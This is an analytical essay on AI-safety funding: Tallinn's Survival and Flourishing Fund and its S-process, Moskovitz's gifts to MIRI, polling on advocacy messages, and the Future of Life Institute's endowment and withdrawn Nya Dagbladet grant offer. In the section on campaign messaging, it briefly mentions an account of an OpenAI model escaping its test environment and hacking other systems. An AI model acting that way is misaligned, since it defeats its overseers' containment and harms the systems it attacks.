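Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three Coefficient Giving grants to Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science videos for YouTube, totaling $7.3 million between 2021 and 2023. That is about 4.5 times what SFF recommended for MIRI in 2025.

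Kurzgesagt covers many subjects and is not a campaign against AI companies. The grants also predate Good Ventures' 2024 cuts, so they are weak evidence of what the foundation would support now. They do show that it was willing to fund work aimed at a mass audience. A science channel can explain a danger without asking viewers to demand anything, so it makes fewer enemies than a group that wants to shut down an industry's main project. Tallinn and Coefficient Giving therefore differ over campaigns with a radical demand rather than over communications in general, and Moskovitz's gift to MIRI has narrowed that difference further.

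### Latitude or agreement

Tallinn has published a list of what he wants his money to achieve. Half of it is restrictions on AI: certification of data centers, speed limits, liability laws, labeling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. The rest is constructive work, such as using AI in healthcare or to assist human intelligence.

In December 2026 Tallinn went further, telling the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI escaped human control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). AI now helps to build more capable AI, he said, and "that process needs to stop". He wanted a moratorium on training new models, but people could keep using existing ones. He hoped this would give humanity time to take its next steps more carefully (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction*).

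That is close to MIRI's position, which is enough to explain his support for MIRI without considering his reputation. A donor who expects extinction within a few years will naturally pay people to warn about it. He also has little reputation for moderation left to protect on this subject, since nothing MIRI is likely to say about AI would sound much more alarming than his own interview.

A donor who is free to make a controversial grant still needs a reason to make it, and agreeing with the group provides one. A controversial grant to a group whose conclusions the donor rejects would therefore be a better test of reputational freedom than a grant to MIRI. SFF's funding of the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation may be a partial example.

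Agreement with a group's aims doesn't guarantee it money either. The Center for AI Policy wanted liability rules and emergency powers, both similar to items on Tallinn's list, but SFF didn't provide the money to keep it open. The evaluators' views matter too. Nearly all the funding recommended for MIRI came from one of SFF's three panels, and two of MIRI's leaders sat on another.

Moskovitz's gift is more informative than Tallinn's about how much reputation constrains donors. He still had large programs to protect, and in 2024 he had written that he did not want to be responsible for the rationalist community, from which MIRI comes. If reputational risk had been decisive, he would not have given. Yet he made the larger gift, perhaps because he had come to agree with MIRI about the danger or had decided that the book had made the subject respectable. Tallinn's freedom may have let him give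 sooner. SFF committed its money before the fundraiser, when MIRI did not know who would support its new strategy, while Moskovitz gave after the fundraiser had succeeded.

### Whether the campaigns changed minds

Experiments on AI messaging are discouraging for groups that lead with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people in which messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about one harm from AI and then said how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The article also says that PauseAI's largest protest, held in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people.

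The order in which a campaign raises topics may matter more than whether it mentions extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people recorded their reactions as they listened. Conservatives and liberals both responded well to an account that began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe.

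Miotti and colleagues would reply that these studies measure the wrong thing. They think a public that vaguely dislikes AI will accept half-measures, and that only an understanding of the extinction risk can sustain a ban that requires countries to give up economic and military advantages. The objection is reasonable if the goal is a ban, because someone angry about a data center may be satisfied when the company builds it elsewhere. But a donor who would settle for safety standards should give the experiments more weight, because people with many different worries can support standards.

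There is little direct evidence on the book's effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys that 89 people completed before and after a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. Afterward, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, so this result is almost no evidence of what the wider public thinks.

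By autumn 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held that view and that about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The campaigns were probably not the main cause. Fortune (2026) compared three resignation posts by AI company employees who warned about safety. Jan Leike's drew 6.1 million views in 2024, Mrinank Sharma's about 1 million in February 2026, and Jacob Coxon's more than 100 million within days that September. Sharma's post reached relatively few people even though the book was already a bestseller and ControlAI had been campaigning for a year. Whatever changed between February and September probably mattered more, and the AI hacking incidents of that summer are an obvious candidate.

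The evidence on legislators is better, especially in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, after 16 months of work by about three policy staff. About half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed who weren't already supporters went on to sign. The article, whose writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. ControlAI signed up 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, or about 70 a year, compared with 45 a year for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But only about half of the 93 were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on Europe, signed up 87 MPs in one year, more than twice ControlAI's rate for MPs, though it had wealthy backers and a popular cause.

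Signing was also easier than it sounds, because the statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and never mentions a ban. Support for a ban came later, in September 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. In a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister to back the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused, and bills introduced by Sobel's procedure rarely become law. ControlAI had not changed policy, though it had plainly changed what some legislators were willing to say.

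The link is weaker in America. MIRI says that several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking. That same September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Green-Lowe had found that mentioning a pause to congressional staff ended the meeting, so the bill is a change regardless of who caused it.

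### Do blunt demands help moderate ones?

Supporters of blunt campaigns argue that such campaigns make milder proposals look reasonable. A senator who has just heard a demand for a worldwide ban may see mandatory audits as a compromise. Candor could also help because, according to Miotti and colleagues, most lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain extinction risk, and experts who believe in it but speak softly sound insincere. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

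*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, is consistent with the compromise argument. When the choice was between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66% preferred standards and 21% the ban. When it was between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. Standards could therefore serve as a compromise between the other two options. But the argument also requires that hearing about a ban makes people favor standards more, which the poll did not test. The institute is also an SFF grantee that favors regulation.

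The opposing argument is that radical demands discredit everyone who works on the problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. The objection has some force because the bill covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Opponents could use the objection to portray more careful bills as bans in disguise. Merve Hickok, who runs a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into opposing camps had polarized policymakers. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) instead argues that talk of future dangers helps AI companies avoid regulation of present ones.

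The most serious version of this worry is that campaigners will be blamed for violence. An account in the name of the man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book was a bestseller, so a post about it is weak evidence that it motivated the attack. But opponents could make the link anyway, and groups that never called for a halt would share the blame.

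Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether legislators can tell the groups apart. Audits look moderate beside a ban only if the two proposals seem to come from different people. A concentrated donor can make the groups harder to tell apart by funding both kinds. In the same 2025 round, SFF supported MIRI, Encode and Secure AI Project, so an opponent of a modest state bill can truthfully say that its advocates share a funder with people who want to stop AI development. Good Ventures' policy grantees once had some protection from that charge because Good Ventures kept its distance from radical groups, but Moskovitz's $10 million has weakened that protection.

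## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round: who checks the donor's choices

In SFF's 2025 round, Tallinn relied on twelve outside evaluators, called Recommenders, to judge the groups he funds, so his grants reflect more opinions than a personal gift like the one Moskovitz made to MIRI. But Tallinn has a say in who the Recommenders are, decides how much money to trust each of them with, and can change the result. The Recommenders can't stop him from making a grant, though they can inform him and argue with him.

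### From application to grant

SFF calls its method the S-process, where S stands for simulation. An applicant normally needs a speculation grant to enter a round. A single Speculator can approve this early award, and Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses the Speculators. SFF says more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Recommenders can add an application that no Speculator supported, but they rarely do.

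The Recommenders then read the applications and draw a value curve for each group, showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the group already has. In 2021 they set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends. They must skim every application that has a speculation grant, but they need not study them all. Over several meetings they discuss the groups they disagree about and revise their curves.

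Tallinn draws curves too, but his show how much he values letting each Recommender direct another dollar. The software uses all these curves to simulate the spending. It distributes each Recommender's share a small amount at a time, always to the group that person thinks would use it best, given what the group has already received from the other Recommenders. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts himself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* says that funders "always have final say".

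An invented example shows how much the donor's curves matter. Suppose a donor has $600,000 and two Recommenders, Ada and Ben, judge a research lab, a discussion forum and a protest campaign. Ada gives the lab's first dollar 10 points and the forum's first dollar 6, and sees no value in the campaign. Ben gives the campaign's first dollar 10 points and sees no value in the other two. Each score falls by 2 points for every $100,000 the group receives.

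If the donor lets Ada direct $400,000, she gives the first $200,000 to the lab. She then values another dollar to the lab at 6 points, the same as the first dollar to the forum, so she splits the remaining $200,000 equally between the lab and the forum. Ben gives all of his $200,000 to the campaign. The donor can also do the reverse and let Ben direct $400,000 and Ada $200,000.

| Donor's choice | Lab | Forum | Campaign |
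|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 through Ada, $200,000 through Ben | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 through Ada, $400,000 through Ben | $200,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

The campaign's grant doubles and the forum gets nothing, although neither Recommender has changed their mind. The result would be the same if Ada thought the campaign was dangerous rather than useless. She can refuse to spend her share on it and try to persuade Ben or the donor, but she has no veto. SFF designed the process this way to favor groups that at least one Recommender is excited about over groups that everyone finds acceptable.

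### The 2025 results

SFF had expected to distribute between $10 million and $20 million in 2025, but recommended $34.33 million. It divided the Recommenders into a Main Track and two specialized tracks. Recommenders on the Freedom Track look for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, and those on the Fairness Track look for ways to use AI to help people with little power. SFF also created a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, by averaging all the Recommenders' curves with equal weight.

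| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | SFF's estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none given | $3.58 million |

The three Freedom Track Recommenders directed 41% of the money, three and a half times the top of SFF's estimate for them. They averaged $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $600,000 in the Fairness Track. In one 2021 round, the Recommender who directed the most money directed only about twice as much as the one who directed the least. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom Track Recommenders' judgment more, or they may have found more groups they wanted to fund. SFF doesn't publish Tallinn's curves or mark his final adjustments, so outsiders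 can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

Little of this money was specifically for freedom. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, and at least $2.2 million of what the Freedom Track recommended must have gone to applications that did not list freedom as an aim. In practice, the track's three Recommenders were general evaluators with a large budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that Recommenders often crossed track boundaries, which makes the totals for each track less meaningful.

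Tallinn often gives more than SFF has estimated. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every S-process round listed from late 2022 through 2024 exceeded its estimate. The first round of 2023 distributed $21 million, against an estimate of $10 million. Applicants can use the estimates as a rough guide, but they do not limit how much Tallinn can give.

The simulated average gives some idea of which groups had broad support. It supplied 74% of the recommendation for FAR AI, a safety research group, and 57% of the one for the Centre for the Governance of AI, but only 3% of Lightcone's and none of MIRI's or Encode's. This would make sense if most Recommenders liked the research groups while a few strongly favored the controversial ones. But the software may also have given MIRI nothing from the average because a few enthusiasts had already met most of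 its needs.

Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, which lets them protect their own reputations and warn other donors but doesn't necessarily block the money. They did so for two of the 88 recommendations SFF published, neither of which was for MIRI, Lightcone or the advocacy groups that SFF supported. Two or more Recommenders disendorsed the grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but SFF still recommended $667,000 for it.

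More money would not have changed the balance much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports what the software would have recommended with a larger budget. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Secure AI Project would together have received 5% of an extra $5 million, the same share as in the actual round. With an extra $15 million, their share would have been 8%. MIRI would have received $30,000 of the extra $5 million, so its supporters had apparently already given it almost as much as they wanted.

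### MIRI's leaders as Recommenders

Two of the Main Track's six Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $46,000 came from the Main Track and $1,561,000 (97%) came from the Freedom Track.

Neither SFF's announcement of the 2025 results nor its short description of the S-process mentions rules on conflicts of interest. Under SFF's 2021 rules, Recommenders declared their conflicts and voted on them at the first meeting. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the group involved but could not otherwise discuss it or direct money to it. Habryka's remark that many evaluators withdraw from judging Lightcone suggests that SFF kept a similar rule. If that rule applied in 2025, the $46,000 came from the other four Main Track Recommenders.

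The Main Track figure is small, as one would expect if Bourgon and Soares had withdrawn. But it could also be small because the other four were unenthusiastic about MIRI or saw that the Freedom Track was already funding it. The published amounts are therefore consistent with a working safeguard but don't prove that one existed.

They also can't rule out indirect influence. The two MIRI leaders spent months in the same process as the people judging their organization. Those people might have been reluctant to criticize it, or might have hoped to win support for their own favorites. There is no evidence that either happened. If either did, it would have affected other people's curves, and the money would still appear under the Freedom Track.

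The Eisenstat Research Program received $251,000 from the Main Track, and MIRI was to receive half of the program's total grant on its behalf. A charity in this position normally passes the money on, so the connection is modest, but SFF does not report whether Bourgon and Soares also withdrew from that decision.

SFF could remove much of the doubt by publishing, next to each grant, how many Recommenders withdrew and from which track, without naming the anonymous ones. Banning everyone with a conflict of interest would be a poor solution, because the people who know AI safety groups best usually work at one.

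### Grants outside the S-process

Tallinn can also give without asking the Recommenders. In 2024, SFF set up an Initiative Committee that looks for projects itself instead of taking applications. Tallinn and two SFF advisors, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, discuss ideas with two to five anonymous voters, who can approve or disapprove each grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists about $16.6 million in grants for 2024. SFF's two S-process rounds that year came to about $24 million, so the committee accounted for roughly 41% of the combined total. Its largest grant was $4 million to Mila, a Canadian AI institute, for work on safe AI. It also gave $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group, which was more than the S-process recommended for the group in 2025. Another $1.72 million went to Lightcone, about the cost of Lightcone's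 FTX settlement.

A small committee suits a donor who wants to act quickly or approach a group that has not applied. But fewer people see the proposal before Tallinn pays, and outsiders don't know who votes. The published list contains only 2024 grants, so it's unclear how much the committee has given since.

In 2024 the committee also made a $200,000 unconditional gift to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was a Freedom Track Recommender that year and again in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) disclosed the gift, and nothing suggests that Tallinn expected particular recommendations in return. Still, a large gift from a donor makes the recipient less independent of him. Two other Recommenders from 2024, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman, also returned in 2025. Experienced evaluators may do better work, but a donor who helps decide whom to invite back can unintentionally end up with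 people who agree with him.

### What outsiders can see

Three of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 chose to remain anonymous, two in the Main Track and one in the Freedom Track. Anonymity protects them from applicants who might pressure them or resent a low score, which may make their judgments more honest. Tallinn and the other Recommenders know who they are and can challenge them, but journalists and rejected applicants can't check them for conflicts of interest. In the Freedom Track, the anonymous Recommender was one of only three people who together directed $14 million.

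SFF publishes what each track recommended for each group, which is more than most funders reveal about internal disagreement. It does not publish the reasons, so readers can see that nearly all of Encode's money came from the Freedom Track, but not why the other tracks recommended less. SFF won't share its evaluations of an applicant without permission, though Recommenders may publish their own if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues.

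Coefficient Giving usually describes the purpose of a grant it publishes, and sometimes the hoped-for result, but does not show how its staff disagreed. Neither it nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) routinely explains its refusals, and both leave some grants off their public lists. Coefficient Giving's evaluators are employees, so they have a manager and can lose their jobs, whereas SFF's Recommenders serve for one round at a time and usually have careers elsewhere. Recommenders are therefore freer to disagree with the donor but harder to hold responsible for a bad grant.

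Tax filings add more information about Good Ventures than about SFF, because American private foundations must file public returns that list their grants. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund" and keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account whose grants the donor recommends and the host charity pays. The host's public return lists the charities it paid but doesn't connect them to particular donors' accounts, so outsiders depend mostly on SFF's own voluntarily published list. Legally required disclosures are no more informative about Moskovitz's personal gifts.

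Both funders have ties to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Tallinn led the company's $124 million investment round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. In 2025, SFF recommended $548,000 for METR, which tests AI companies' models, and $311,000 for SaferAI, which rates the companies' safety practices. Tallinn could gain financially if these groups judged Anthropic leniently.

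There is little sign that they have. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to about 1.7. The moratorium Tallinn wants would probably also hurt his investment. His stake is public knowledge, so readers can take it into account, though SFF does not mention it beside the grants to METR and SaferAI in its list.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. Its claim that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, including a section on conflicts in investigating and recommending grants.

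| | SFF | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Outsiders, some of them anonymous | Its own staff |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Known mainly from an earlier round | Published summary |
| Explanation of grants | Amount from each track | Purpose of the grant |
| Legal disclosure | Host charity's return, without donors' accounts | Good Ventures' foundation return |
| Tie to Anthropic | Tallinn's investment | Karnofsky's marriage and job |

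Coefficient Giving has clearer rules, while SFF shows more clearly how much its evaluators disagreed. Neither gives outsiders any power over the donor. Good Ventures can overrule Coefficient Giving's staff, as it did in 2024, and Tallinn can overrule SFF's Recommenders.

### The unilateralist's curse

This lack of a veto exposes the field to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic funder decides whether a project gets funded. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyzed the danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

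Suppose a project's true value is −0.5, so it does more harm than good. Each funder estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and pays if the estimate is above zero. A single funder pays for the project if the error is greater than 0.5, which happens 31% of the time. Five equally careful funders all decline with probability 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so the project gets money 84% of the time.

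Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest two remedies besides sharing information. Funders can defer to the group, for example by voting, or each can require a higher estimate of a project's value before funding it alone, because a project nobody else will fund is probably worse than it looks.

In this model, several cautious funders do better than one ordinary funder. If each of the five funders requires an estimated value of about 1 instead of 0, the harmful project's chance of getting money falls back to 31%. A good project with a true value of +0.5 would still find at least one supporter 85% of the time, compared with 69% if there were only one funder requiring an estimated value above 0.

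SFF has a similar problem among its own Recommenders. If twelve people each estimated the harmful project's value independently, at least one would favor it 99% of the time. Averaging their estimates would approve the harmful project only 4% of the time and still approve the good project 96% of the time. By this measure, SFF takes an unnecessary risk when it lets individual enthusiasts direct most of the money and allocates only 10% by the simulated average.

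But the model assumes everyone is equally well informed. An SFF Recommender may have spent days studying a group that most others have only skimmed, and averaging would then give too little weight to the best judgment available. Recommenders also talk to each other before finalizing their curves, which reduces the risk. A mildly enthusiastic Recommender usually directs little money to a group. It would make sense for SFF to rely on enthusiasts for research grants, where failure mostly wastes money, and on the average judgment for campaigns that could discredit other groups.

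### Why the reason for a refusal matters

Applied to donors, the curse suggests that Tallinn should be wary of any group that Good Ventures has refused. The best reply is that a refusal is evidence against a group only if Good Ventures refused it because of its work, not to protect other programs.

Using the same numbers, suppose a project is equally likely to have a true value of +0.5 or −0.5, and four funders independently refuse it on its merits. Each funder is 2.24 times as likely to refuse a harmful project as a good one, so four refusals make the odds about 25 to 1 that the project is harmful. A fifth funder's favorable estimate would lower those odds only to 11 to 1, so that funder should normally refuse too.

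Suppose all four refused in order to protect unrelated programs, and would have refused whatever the project's value. Their refusals are then no evidence of that value, and the fifth funder's favorable estimate makes the odds 2.24 to 1 that the project is good. If each refusal instead had an even chance of being made for this reason, the four together would make the odds only about 3 to 1 that the project is harmful.

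Funders often keep their reasons private or have several at once, as Open Philanthropy did with the Center for AI Policy. Tallinn can sometimes learn more by asking the foundation's advisers what they would have recommended if its reputation had not been a concern. Eli Rose's praise for LessWrong after Good Ventures withdrew is evidence of this kind, so the foundation's refusal is a weak reason for Tallinn to avoid Lightcone.

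The reply does not work when the scandal a foundation fears would also hurt AI safety. If a funder refuses a campaign because it expects trouble, Tallinn should treat the refusal as serious evidence about how likely trouble is, even if the funder was thinking mainly of its own programs.

### Moskovitz joins the 2026 round

SFF expected its 2026 Main Round, which includes the three tracks, to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but now expects it to distribute $63.64 million. Its list of grants names Moskovitz alongside Tallinn on about 70 of 115 recommendations.

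The list gives two amounts for each shared grant, apparently in the order of the donors' names. If so, Moskovitz is providing about $29 million and Tallinn about $34 million, including $9 million in matching pledges. Tallinn's total is almost the same as the whole 2025 round, so nearly all of the growth came from Moskovitz, who has large programs in other causes.

| Group | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
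| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000, plus up to $493,000 in matching funds | $3,011,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | $1,360,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $254,000 | $785,000 |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |

These figures are stronger evidence of Moskovitz's willingness to support the rationalist community than his pledge to Lightcone Commons is. He was giving the community's main organization at least four times as much as Tallinn was, and also helping to pay for PauseAI's protests. As with his gift to MIRI, the money is in his name and not Good Ventures', so the foundation may still be unwilling to fund these groups.

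Moskovitz is also the closest the S-process has had to an outside check in these two rounds, because he doesn't depend on Tallinn for money or future invitations. SFF's rules call for the funders to agree on the Recommenders, which would give him some influence over the advice Tallinn receives as well as his own. But the announcement of the 2026 round listed only Tallinn as a funder, so Moskovitz may have joined after SFF chose the Recommenders. The two donors also draw on many of the same evaluations, so when both fund a group, that is weaker evidence of its quality than if they had investigated it separately.

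### New rounds for animals and climate

In 2026 SFF also opened separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, meaning technologies that improve people's own bodies and minds. Each round had its own group of specialist Recommenders, and SFF planned to give out $2 million to $4 million of Tallinn's money in each. SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November but had published none by mid-November.

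The animal round is partly about AI. SFF argues that how people treat animals now may affect how future AI systems treat all sentient beings. But it also invited applications for ordinary animal welfare work, including alternatives to meat and campaigns for new laws. The climate round is also open to projects with no connection to AI.

If both rounds reach their upper estimates, Tallinn will have $8 million in animal and climate grants that a controversy over AI could affect. Under the invented risks from the earlier example, the expected loss is $8,000, which would rarely change a decision about a $1 million AI grant.

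That figure may be too low for animal groups that depend on persuading legislators. But neither round commits Tallinn to supporting the same groups next year. A foundation that has spent a decade building a farm animal program has staff, partners and unfinished campaigns to protect. Tallinn would have to fund these causes for some years before he had much of that to protect.

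## The Future of Life Institute: one very large gift and one withdrawn grant offer

Tallinn decides each year how much to give through SFF, so he can reconsider. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, instead made one very large gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2021, after which he could not reconsider. FLI campaigns for strict rules on AI and also makes grants. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in 2014 with Tallinn and others. Tegmark is its president and Tallinn is one of its five directors.

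Since 2021 FLI has hardly needed other donors, so it is a good test of what an advocacy group does when no funder can restrain it. In 2022 it offered $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of a far-right Swedish website, then withdrew the offer.

### How the gift became an endowment

The creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent Buterin a huge quantity of their coins as a marketing stunt, so they could say he owned half the supply. In May 2021 he gave many of them away, including over 50 trillion that he sent, along with other tokens, to a fund for Covid relief in India. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, valued that donation at $1.2 billion. Buterin was therefore not a concentrated donor.

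*The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reports that FLI's share was worth $665.8 million. FLI had started the year of the gift with $2.4 million. The coins' real value was uncertain because selling so many could push the price down. Buterin later said he had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for them, but it got about $500 million.

The table combines tax filings from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* with accounts that the institute filed with the German parliament's lobbying register.

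| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the coins when received, 2021 | $665.8 million |
| Loss on asset sales, 2021 | $123.6 million |
| FLI's net assets, end of 2021 | $537.1 million |
| Investment losses, 2022 | $150.8 million |
| Grants to other charities, 2022 | $372.7 million |
| FLI's net assets, end of 2022 | $11.6 million |

The losses in those two years came to $274 million, about 41% of the gift's original value. FLI probably moved most of the $372.7 million elsewhere as savings rather than spending it on projects. An FLI spokesperson told Bordelon that the vast majority of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets, and called this routine. These transfers make the money harder to trace. FLI reported net assets of only $5.1 million on its tax return for 2024, although it can draw on far more.

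The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes the gift as unconditional and part of it as an endowment. FLI raised little money in 2025 and used the gift to cover the shortfall. It accepts no money from governments or AI companies, a rule that an endowment makes easier to keep. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, closed because it lacked the money for a yearly budget equal to 0.3% of what FLI held at the end of 2021.

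Nobody seems to have decided that FLI should be this rich. Buterin chose to support it, but he says he expected to give at most a twentieth of what it received. No grantmaker had to judge whether an institute with a yearly income of about $500,000 could use $500 million well.

### What the money paid for

FLI first announced a $25 million grant program for reducing existential risks, those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) credited Buterin and the Shiba Inu community with making the program possible. By early 2024, four groups that FLI had funded were advising the US government's AI Safety Institute, and FLI's lobbyists had helped get rules on general-purpose models into the European Union's AI Act.

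FLI spent $180,000 lobbying Congress in 2023. That November, Tallinn said safety research would not be ready in time, so he would focus on regulation and perhaps on hiring lobbyists. FLI can't use its endowment for unlimited lobbying, however, because the legal cap on lobbying by charities applies to it.

In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5 million on staff. Its grants totaled almost four fifths as much as SFF's 2025 round. If the whole $372.7 million had gone into the endowment, it could have paid for about eight years of spending at this rate, before any investment returns.

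FLI's largest recent campaign, Protect What's Human, grew out of a private January meeting in New Orleans. The roughly 90 leaders who attended learned who else was there only when they arrived. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) reports that the campaign had $8 million for advertising, about as much as MIRI's entire 2026 budget. More than 700 public figures signed the accompanying declaration. The organizations listed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI.

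FLI's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". Each of those four would offend some of a large foundation's partners. FLI has few partners outside AI to lose, and no donor whose annual gift depends on FLI avoiding such people. After the November 2026 midterms, FLI's head of US policy declared in *Statement* that the "pro-human movement" was winning (Kleinman 2026).

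### The offer to Nya Dagbladet

The same willingness to work with people across the political spectrum had gone badly wrong in 2022. Nya Dagbladet calls itself an independent daily newspaper, but Expo, a Swedish anti-racist magazine, calls it pro-Nazi. In 2020, Nya Dagbladet's editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, marked Holocaust Remembrance Day with an editorial disputing that six million Jews were killed. Before Sweden's 2022 election, another of the newspaper's editors urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

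On August 1, 2022, the senior editors held the first meeting of a Nya Dagbladet Foundation, whose stated purpose was to promote independent journalism. That month Tegmark signed a letter of intent promising the foundation $100,000 once it was officially registered.

Tegmark's letter entered the public record because an official in Dalarna County doubted that the foundation's starting funds, about $9,500, were enough. Andersson replied that an American foundation had approved a large grant, and the letter went into the county's files. The county refused to count money the foundation had not yet received, but registered the foundation on October 20, which met the condition in the letter.

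The Future of Life Institute withdrew its grant offer in November, according to its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). In its checks, the institute had found that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories.

Expo obtained the letter through a public records request and contacted FLI on December 15. Tegmark replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia" and asked where Expo had got what he called incorrect information. His statement was accurate if only a signed contract counts as approval, but it left out that FLI had decided in August that it intended to make the grant. After Expo showed him the letter, Tegmark stopped answering. FLI later explained that his mother had died on the day Expo first wrote.

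Anthony Aguirre, another director, confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and did not plan to. FLI's lawyers then wrote that FLI had made this decision before Expo's inquiry. Neither Aguirre nor the lawyers explained why the letter existed. Expo published its report on January 13, 2023, and FLI posted its full statement five days later.

Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet, and its website carried his podcast, on which Tegmark had been a guest. Expo found no other connection between Tegmark and the website, and could not establish whether this one was related to the offer. FLI denied nepotism. It said that the newspaper had never paid Shapiro, that the proposal requested no money for him, and that he planned no further association with the newspaper. That response does not address whether the connection made Tegmark more inclined to trust the applicant.

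### What failed, and who caught it

FLI described its grant process as seven steps. It receives a proposal, vets it, tentatively decides to fund it, tells the applicant, carries out due diligence, offers a contract and pays. Nya Dagbladet's proposal got through the first four steps and was rejected at the fifth. FLI concluded that its vetting had been insufficient but its due diligence had worked.

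One commenter on *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy* was not convinced. They guessed that due diligence usually meant formalities, such as confirming an applicant's identity, because a funder that regularly judged grants on their merits only after promising the money would cause a lot of trouble for itself and its applicants. They suspected that something had gone very wrong with this grant.

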